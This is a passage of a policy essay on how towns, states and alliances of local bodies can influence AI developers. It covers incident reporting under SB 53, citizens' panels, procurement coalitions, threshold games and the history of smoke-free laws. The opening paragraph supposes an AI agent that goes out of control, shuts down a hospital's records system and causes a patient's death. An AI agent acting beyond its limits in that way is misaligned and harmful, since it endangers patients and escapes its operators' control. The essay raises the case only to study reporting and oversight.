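A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and say whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. Suppose an AI agent got out of control and shut down a hospital's records system, and a patient died. A nurse could supply the date and describe what happened, but would probably not know which model the agent used, let alone whether its developer was running it internally. Residents could almost never detect the fourth kind of incident, because only the developer sees how a model behaves toward it.

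The list omits most harms that a town would notice. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) objected that the act does not cover disinformation, environmental damage or discrimination. The act also leaves out AI that governments use to score people, such as the welfare model that Amsterdam tested.

Nobody outside the state government can yet tell whether any resident has filed a report, because the portal's page shows no count and the act exempts the reports from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary each year.

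Even that summary may miss incidents that residents report. Under the act, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. The summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed. A separate count of public reports received, reviewed and rejected would fix this without exposing secrets. In the meantime, a council or hospital that files a report could publish its own account of the incident.

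Residents can also write to the company. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must include a way for people to contact the developer, but this provision does not require the developer to reply.

Outside researchers have had more access. In 2026 Anthropic let several groups analyse about 250,000 conversations with its models under privacy safeguards, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* says the groups could publish inconvenient results. A university could use similar access to study how people seek medical or legal help from a chatbot and share its findings with local clinics, but the company decides which researchers get access.

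### Proposals that would bind a developer

All the routes so far leave the final choice with the company. Ovadya and colleagues have set out what it would mean to move that choice, in stages, to a democratic process such as a citizens' panel. Their Democracy Levels framework borrows its form from the levels of automation for driverless cars. The third column applies it to releases:

| Level | What the democratic process does | For a model release |
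|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the company | A panel comments on a planned release |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it under rules set beforehand | A panel sets release conditions, subject to a published veto procedure |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The conditions stand, if they are feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set event occurs | A panel meets whenever a model crosses a threshold |
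| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes happen | Panels choose which releases need a panel |

Anthropic's 2023 exercise reached level 1 at most. Ovadya and colleagues mention that a company might place release decisions at level 2 while giving the public more power over its rules for behavior. A company can also make a decision binding for only two years, or only until a model passes a particular test.

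Higher levels require representative, well-informed panel members and a process that resists manipulation. The company must be able to bind itself, legally or technically, and the public must know about the process and accept its results. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels before these conditions are met, because doing so could bind a company to a bad decision.

At levels 1 and 2 the developer can reject the result, and at any level it can refuse to begin unless a law requires it to. A company can give away part of its authority, as Anthropic has done. Its trust must approve releases that depend heavily on comparisons with competitors, but the trustees' role is not to represent any place.

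The framework is also weak on place. A panel represents a "constituent population", which for a model used worldwide means a sample of the world's users or residents. An alternative is to draw towns by lot instead of individuals, and let each town's council or residents' panel send a member. Twenty such members could describe effects on clinics, schools and local offices that scattered individuals may not see. They would still represent a tiny share of the places affected, and a developer would have to decide how many seats each country gets.

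*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes a Participation Ledger, which records people's contributions, and three tools to go with it. Residents' complaints become tests that staff can rerun on every new version of a system. "Capability Vouchers" let authorised community stewards restrict or pause a particular function. "Participation Credits" pay contributors when their tests keep proving useful.

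A city library might use a chatbot to translate letters about benefits. If residents find that it confuses two dates in Somali, the library can turn their examples into a test. If an update fails that test, a steward can pause the translation function until the vendor fixes it. The steward's power ends at the adoption boundary, the ledger's term for the organisation that has agreed to the rules. Here that is the library, which can write them into its contract. The developer of the underlying model could ignore the voucher, and the function would keep running everywhere else.

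This scheme can easily represent a community body because the stewards come from the library's own users. It has not yet been shown to work in practice. Its design draws on documents from four urban projects, and the only test so far checked that the ledger's data format works.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose in *The Last Vote* that companies and governments share decisions about deploying high-risk systems with civil society, affected communities and other groups, who could veto deployments. Committees could order design changes, restrictions or a shutdown when a system passed a set risk score. The plan would take six years, starting with pilots in city governments, then adding shutdown powers in the third and fourth years and local oversight boards in the fifth and sixth. Those boards would handle systems with local effects, such as tools that write teaching materials, so a town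 would not get its own say over the release of a general-purpose model.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that their plan has little means of forcing powerful companies to comply, and no clear method for deciding who legitimately speaks for a community. A national law would have to compel the companies. Communities could choose representatives by election or by lot, though the representatives would also need pay. Paying 24 of them $400 a day for 40 days a year would cost $384,000, which Anthropic takes in about every three minutes at its recent rate of revenue. The money should still come through an independent fund, as it did for the Swedish municipalities that considered nuclear waste.

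Such a body could not review everything, so it would need a rule for choosing cases. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers part of one. It proposes participatory decision-making when groups with a legitimate stake in the outcome have a lasting disagreement about values, and gathering more information when facts are missing. Under this rule, experts would assess whether a model can help to design a virus, while the steering body would decide whether a companion chatbot should be open to 13-year-olds.

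### Speed, secrecy and security

Developers would first object that panels are too slow. Liverpool's panel took ten months from planning to charter, and a company that waited that long for each model would fall behind its competitors. The usual reply is that a panel can set thresholds in advance instead of deciding on individual releases. A standing panel could also answer within 30 days, the time Anthropic gives its expert reviewers.

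Release rules set in advance require judgment when they are applied. In its own policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A panel could rule that no model may be widely available while it substantially helps amateurs make biological weapons, but someone would still have to judge whether a given model did. If that person worked for the developer, the rule would constrain the developer less than it seemed to.

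Competition makes delay riskier, because a veto over one developer might move its customers to another with weaker safeguards. Anthropic makes the same argument against pausing alone. Its policy partly addresses this problem by making some commitments apply only when it can be confident that rivals are acting with similar care. A community's conditions could work the same way, but a law that applied to every developer would address the problem more reliably.

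A few residents could read a company's risk assessments under the terms Anthropic sets for outside reviewers. Companies would object that the assessments contain trade secrets and details that could help attackers, but Anthropic promises to show its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and to give outside reviewers a version with almost nothing removed. Reviewers must keep confidential details to themselves but may publish their disagreements. Residents would know things they could not explain to their neighbors, who would have to trust their judgment, so the terms should at least let residents publish their vote and their reasons in general form.

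Security is the best reason to keep outsiders away from a model. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity center, cites reports that three people gained unauthorised access to Mythos even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected partners. Each additional person with access gives intruders another way in. But a community body can have useful views on a dangerous model without using it. It could advise on how much of the $100 million in credits should go to small utilities, or whether those utilities should get help installing repairs before a model of that strength goes on general sale.

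In Anthropic's survey, Americans trusted independent experts more than twice as much as state and local government, so a steering body made up of mayors might add little public confidence. A body of residents chosen by lot and advised by experts would avoid some of that distrust, though the survey included no question about such a body.

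## Alliances of local bodies

A developer can do without any single town's business, so a town that wants more than the right to refuse needs partners. Local bodies can work together mainly by buying on the same terms, sharing tests and information, and passing matching laws.

### Buying on the same terms

In 2023 San José, California, asked software vendors how their products used data, and the vendors were reluctant to say. Staff in other cities had run into the same problem. About 50 agencies met that November to found the GovAI Coalition, which is separate from the research organisation GovAI, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members at over 900 agencies (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). San José's council voted that month to turn it into an independent non-profit. Board members will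 serve as individuals, with no seats reserved for particular cities, ArcaMax reported, so a board vote will not commit any city.

The GovAI Coalition's main tools are a fact sheet and a contract addendum. In the AI FactSheet, a vendor answers 23 questions about what its system is for, what data trained it and how well it performs. The addendum has ten provisions, including rules on bias and human oversight, and requires the vendor to keep its FactSheet up to date (GovAI Coalition, *A Guide to Our Deliverables*, 2024).

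The coalition hoped to have 200 completed FactSheets by March 2025. That August, the GovAI Coalition (2025) reported "50+" in its slides, although its membership had grown from about 150 to 850 agencies in the meantime. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Twenty-two FactSheets got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure but gave no number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test.

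Vendors had understandable reasons for this. The coalition publishes many FactSheets, so competitors can read them, and one vendor saw the form as a chance to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Small companies that build on a developer's general-purpose model often do not know what data it was trained on. A town therefore learns least from the FactSheet about the general-purpose model, which the developer controls.

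There is little evidence that vendors changed what they offer. One privacy specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues about a vendor that gave imperfect answers but kept talking, which let the agency and the vendor improve the system together. Johnson and colleagues heard of a drone company that admitted its software was inaccurate in some conditions, so the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of them. Johnson and colleagues also heard of vendors that would not fill in the form. Neither study reports that a developer changed a general-purpose model.

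Pooled buying has done more to lower prices than to give local bodies a say over the systems they buy. Under a statewide agreement, California's cities and counties can buy ChatGPT Enterprise with a 50% discount on usage and no minimum order, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*. The state had already negotiated a 50% discount on Anthropic's Claude, as the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) announced. OpenAI's announcement mentions no right to test the system or to get notice when the model changes, though the contract may include such rights.

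New York State has written such terms into its standard AI clauses, which bar vendors from training on state data, require 90 days' written notice before any deployment and let the state demand an independent audit. But Sofi (2026), in *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*, found nothing in the public announcements to show whether these clauses apply to the Google model behind an assistant for more than 100,000 state employees.

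Joint buying can also spread a bad contract. In cooperative purchasing, one state negotiates and other governments sign the same terms. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) found that a single cooperative program had handled more than four-fifths of the state AI contracts in one national dataset. Contracts in that dataset ran for seven years on average. Of 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah, 77% were boilerplate and only 2.4%, about 90, dealt with fairness and accountability. A town that joins such a contract usually cannot add terms later, so the coalition needs to approach the lead state before that state signs.

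### Sharing tests and information

New York's counties have begun to share their evaluations of AI products. By July 2026, 32 of the 62 counties were using a platform that held 20 completed evaluations, according to CAI (2026), the company that built it. When a county executive asks about a transcription tool, an official can now read another county's review of it. County IT managers write and score these reviews, which are useful but do not replace tests of the product.

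Towns that pool their tests can detect changes in an AI product that each might miss alone. Suppose a town checks its chatbot with 200 real questions from residents, and the chatbot gets 5% wrong. The 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so if an update raised the error rate to 7%, the town could easily mistake the change for chance. Twenty towns that pooled their questions would have 4,000 and a margin of about 0.7 points, so they would almost certainly notice the increase. They would need to use similar questions and the same version of the product.

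The main shared resource for laws and policies is the AI Localism Repository, the GovLab's database of local measures. According to *Introducing the Updated AI Localism Repository* (2024), the database sorts measures into principles, policies, processes and procurement, and tags each with values such as consent or transparency. A town clerk can look up how Reykjavik divides AI tools into four classes, from open use to prohibited, or read the sentence Detroit is adding to each of its 300 or so annual requests for proposals. None of the categories records whether a measure worked. In *AI Localism in Action* (2025), the GovLab urged cities to publish evaluations and accounts of what went wrong, because records of local projects often stay in internal files and the next city has to start from scratch.

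### How much leverage numbers give

A tenth of the US population is about 34 million people, or the population of 425 towns of 80,000. The 20 or so largest cities together have about as many people, and California alone has more. An alliance of towns therefore needs hundreds of council votes to cover as many people as a single act of the California legislature.

The table compares one town with 425, using OpenAI's revenue of about $40 billion a year. It assumes that each town employs 800 people and would pay $30 a month for each of them:

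| | One town | 425 towns |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue if every resident used ChatGPT | $2.7 million | $1.1 billion |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | 0.007% | 2.8% |
| Yearly revenue from town staff | $288,000 | $122 million |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | 0.0007% | 0.3% |

Towns can hardly stop residents from using ChatGPT at home, so their leverage over OpenAI is nearer to 0.3% than 2.8%. They have far more leverage over small vendors. If ten towns cancelled contracts worth $50,000 each, a company that earns $5 million a year from local governments would lose a tenth of that revenue. But that company rents its model from a developer and cannot change it.

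Towns also need an alternative to switch to, such as an openly licensed model. But Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, warns in his foreword to Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues' *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that people without the data, computers and expertise to run such a model may still be unable to use it.

By March 2024 the GovAI Coalition's member agencies represented more than 100 million Americans, nearly a third of the country. Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse* likens the coalition to the unions that bargained over AI in 2023. Unlike union members, who strike together, each agency decides for itself whether to use the addendum and whether to buy.

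### A joint refusal as a threshold game

Game theorists study situations in which a joint effort succeeds only if enough people take part. Suppose ten towns use the same permit software and want the vendor to promise notice before it changes the software's AI model. The vendor will give in only if at least six towns refuse to renew. A town that refuses loses 2 points through extra staff time and slower permits. The promise is worth 5 points to each town, and if the vendor gives in, all ten towns get it.

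| Other towns that refuse | Result if this town refuses | Result if it renews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Exactly 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 |

A town gains by refusing only if exactly five others refuse. If fewer do, it loses 2 points and gets nothing, and if more do, it would have got the promise anyway. If p is the chance that exactly five others refuse, refusing is worthwhile when 5p is greater than 2, so p must exceed 40%. When the nine other councils decide independently, and each is equally likely to refuse, p never rises above about 26%, so a careful council waits. If all ten councils reason this way, nobody refuses, although every town would be 3 points better off if all of them did.

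Councils can improve the odds of a joint refusal by talking first. Each town can sign a pledge to refuse that takes effect only once six towns have signed, so none risks refusing alone. American states use the same device in the National Popular Vote compact, an agreement on presidential elections that takes effect only when its members hold a majority of electoral votes. A seventh town could still stay out and benefit from what the others win. To prevent that, the alliance can ask for terms that cover only its members, and then a town never does worse by signing. Contracts can be limited to members in this way, but a change to the model itself usually cannot, because it reaches every customer.

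The vendor can also break the alliance by making one member a better offer, so an alliance needs more members than the minimum. If exactly six towns have signed and the vendor gives one of them a discount worth 4 points, that town does better by leaving, and the other five lose the promise. With eight members and members-only terms, the vendor would have to win over three towns with discounts worth more than 3 points each.

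Towns competing for investment may be offered much more than a software discount. A data center company can offer millions in taxes or community funds to whichever town says yes, and the towns that refused still face higher electricity prices. Written agreements not to compete do not always hold. In 2019 Kansas and Missouri agreed to stop paying companies to move across the state line that divides the Kansas City area, but in 2025 Kansas persuaded the Kansas City Chiefs football team to move from Missouri by offering public bonds for a new stadium.

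### Whether many local laws move higher governments

Dave Rollo's hope that hundreds of cities would copy Bloomington's ban on superintelligence avoids this problem because it relies on publicity instead of market power. Smoke-free laws began in towns, so they are a good test of whether such copying leads higher levels of government to act.

Berkeley, California, restricted smoking in restaurants in 1977. Other towns copied it and went further, and in 1990 San Luis Obispo banned smoking in nearly all indoor public places, including bars. California passed a statewide workplace law in 1994 and extended it to bars in 1998. Today 28 states ban smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars. Local laws therefore led many states to act, though California took 17 years. Congress ended smoking on domestic flights, but almost fifty years after Berkeley's restrictions it has never passed a general law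 on workplaces or restaurants.

The tobacco industry responded to local smoking rules by seeking state laws that would preempt them. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, admitted in 1995 that the industry could not win in the towns and had made state preemption its first priority. In 1994, Philip Morris backed a California ballot measure that would have replaced local rules with a weaker state standard, but about 70% of voters rejected it. The industry did better in other states. At the end of 2004, 19 states still barred towns from passing stricter rules for at least some workplaces or restaurants, though the number had fallen to 12 five years later.

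Smoke-free ordinances had strengths that a ban on superintelligence lacks. Each one protected local waiters and diners from the day it took effect, whatever the next town did. Anyone could see a breach and report it. The ordinances also gave advocates evidence to show legislatures. In Helena, Montana, heart attack admissions fell to 24 during the six months in 2002 when the city enforced its ban, from an average of 40 in the same months of other years, though the numbers were small and later studies of larger areas generally found weaker effects. Some businesses also came to support restrictions, including California's restaurant association, which backed the statewide law because it did not want diners to drive to towns that still allowed smoking.

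Bloomington's ordinance had none of these strengths, and copying it in 400 other towns would add no evidence about what a ban does. Law professor Fred Cate told Indiana Public Media that it was "likely to accomplish virtually nothing", though it did draw attention to the issue.

Preemption has also come sooner for AI than it did for tobacco. By the time tobacco companies sought state preemption, smoke-free towns had residents who would defend their laws. California preempted local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers in 2025, before any city had such a law with supporters to defend it. Hundreds of local bans might push Congress to act, but developers would then ask for a single national rule, which could bar stricter local ones, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets only a minimum.

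National governments and the European Commission have started to act on AI models without waiting for towns to act. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible international oversight body. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described the statement as only a call to action and noted that Britain, which did not sign it, was still considering whether to require reports of serious AI incidents.

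The comparison with tobacco holds best for local rules that people can see working, such as limits on police cameras, conditions on classroom chatbots and zoning for data centers. New York's statewide pause on data center permits came after many towns had passed moratoria, although nobody can say how much the towns influenced the governor. Rollo's claim is therefore plausible over a decade or two for rules on how AI is used, but weak for bans on a kind of model that no town can identify.

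### A division of labor between levels

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied which tasks suit small organizations and which suit large ones. In the early 1970s, she and her students compared police in Indianapolis with police in small neighboring communities. Residents of the small communities generally got quicker responses and rated their police more highly. Her later research on metropolitan areas across the United States found that crime laboratories worked better when many departments shared one.

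Ostrom then turned to shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features of arrangements that had lasted for generations. The eighth, "nested enterprises", applies to resources that are part of a larger system. Small groups manage local matters, and larger bodies made up of those groups handle what none could do alone. In one of her cases from the northern Philippines, nine irrigation societies each maintained their own ditches and together kept rebuilding a dam that the river regularly washed away.

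Applied to AI, her idea gives each level the tasks it can do well:

| Level | Tasks | What is missing in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Town, school board or hospital board | Notice harm, set conditions of use, refuse purchases | An office that must answer its reports |
| State | Pool reports, test the products that public bodies buy, take developers and vendors to court | A testing laboratory, and legal protection for stricter local rules on use |
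| Nation | Test models before release and enforce rules against developers | A federal law that requires the tests |

Suppose a clinic's patients complain that its transcription program confuses the doses of two medicines when they speak with a Somali accent. The clinic stops using the program and reports the error to the state. The state collects recordings from 40 clinics and finds the same error in three products built on one developer's model. A national regulator then orders the developer to correct the model or warn every customer, and the clinic learns when the program is safe to use again. A town could not have traced the fault to the model on its own, and the regulator would probably not have tested for it.

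The irrigators Ostrom studied depended on the same river and could inspect each other's ditches, but an AI developer is not a member of any town, and residents cannot see what it does. The higher levels of an alliance therefore need powers to inspect and punish that many of Ostrom's groups managed without.

Some of those powers exist. New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to submit safety evaluations before they deploy a model, according to Sofi. The federal government relies mostly on agreements with companies. Under the White House accord, which has no enforcement mechanism, companies have committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, CNA reported.

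Reports from towns have even less effect. California's emergency office can set a resident's report aside, and neither the FactSheets nor New York's county reviews lead to a binding order on developers. States could start by requiring a public reply by a set date, which citizens' panels also need from their hosts.

Towns could pay for a shared laboratory to test AI products without waiting for a state. If each of the GovAI Coalition's 900 agencies contributed $2,000 a year, the laboratory would have $1.8 million a year, enough for perhaps eight to ten testers. That is 12 times the $150,000 grant funding the coalition's move to non-profit status. The laboratory might struggle to get enough members, since agencies that pay nothing could still read the published results, so it might give paying members first choice of which products to test.
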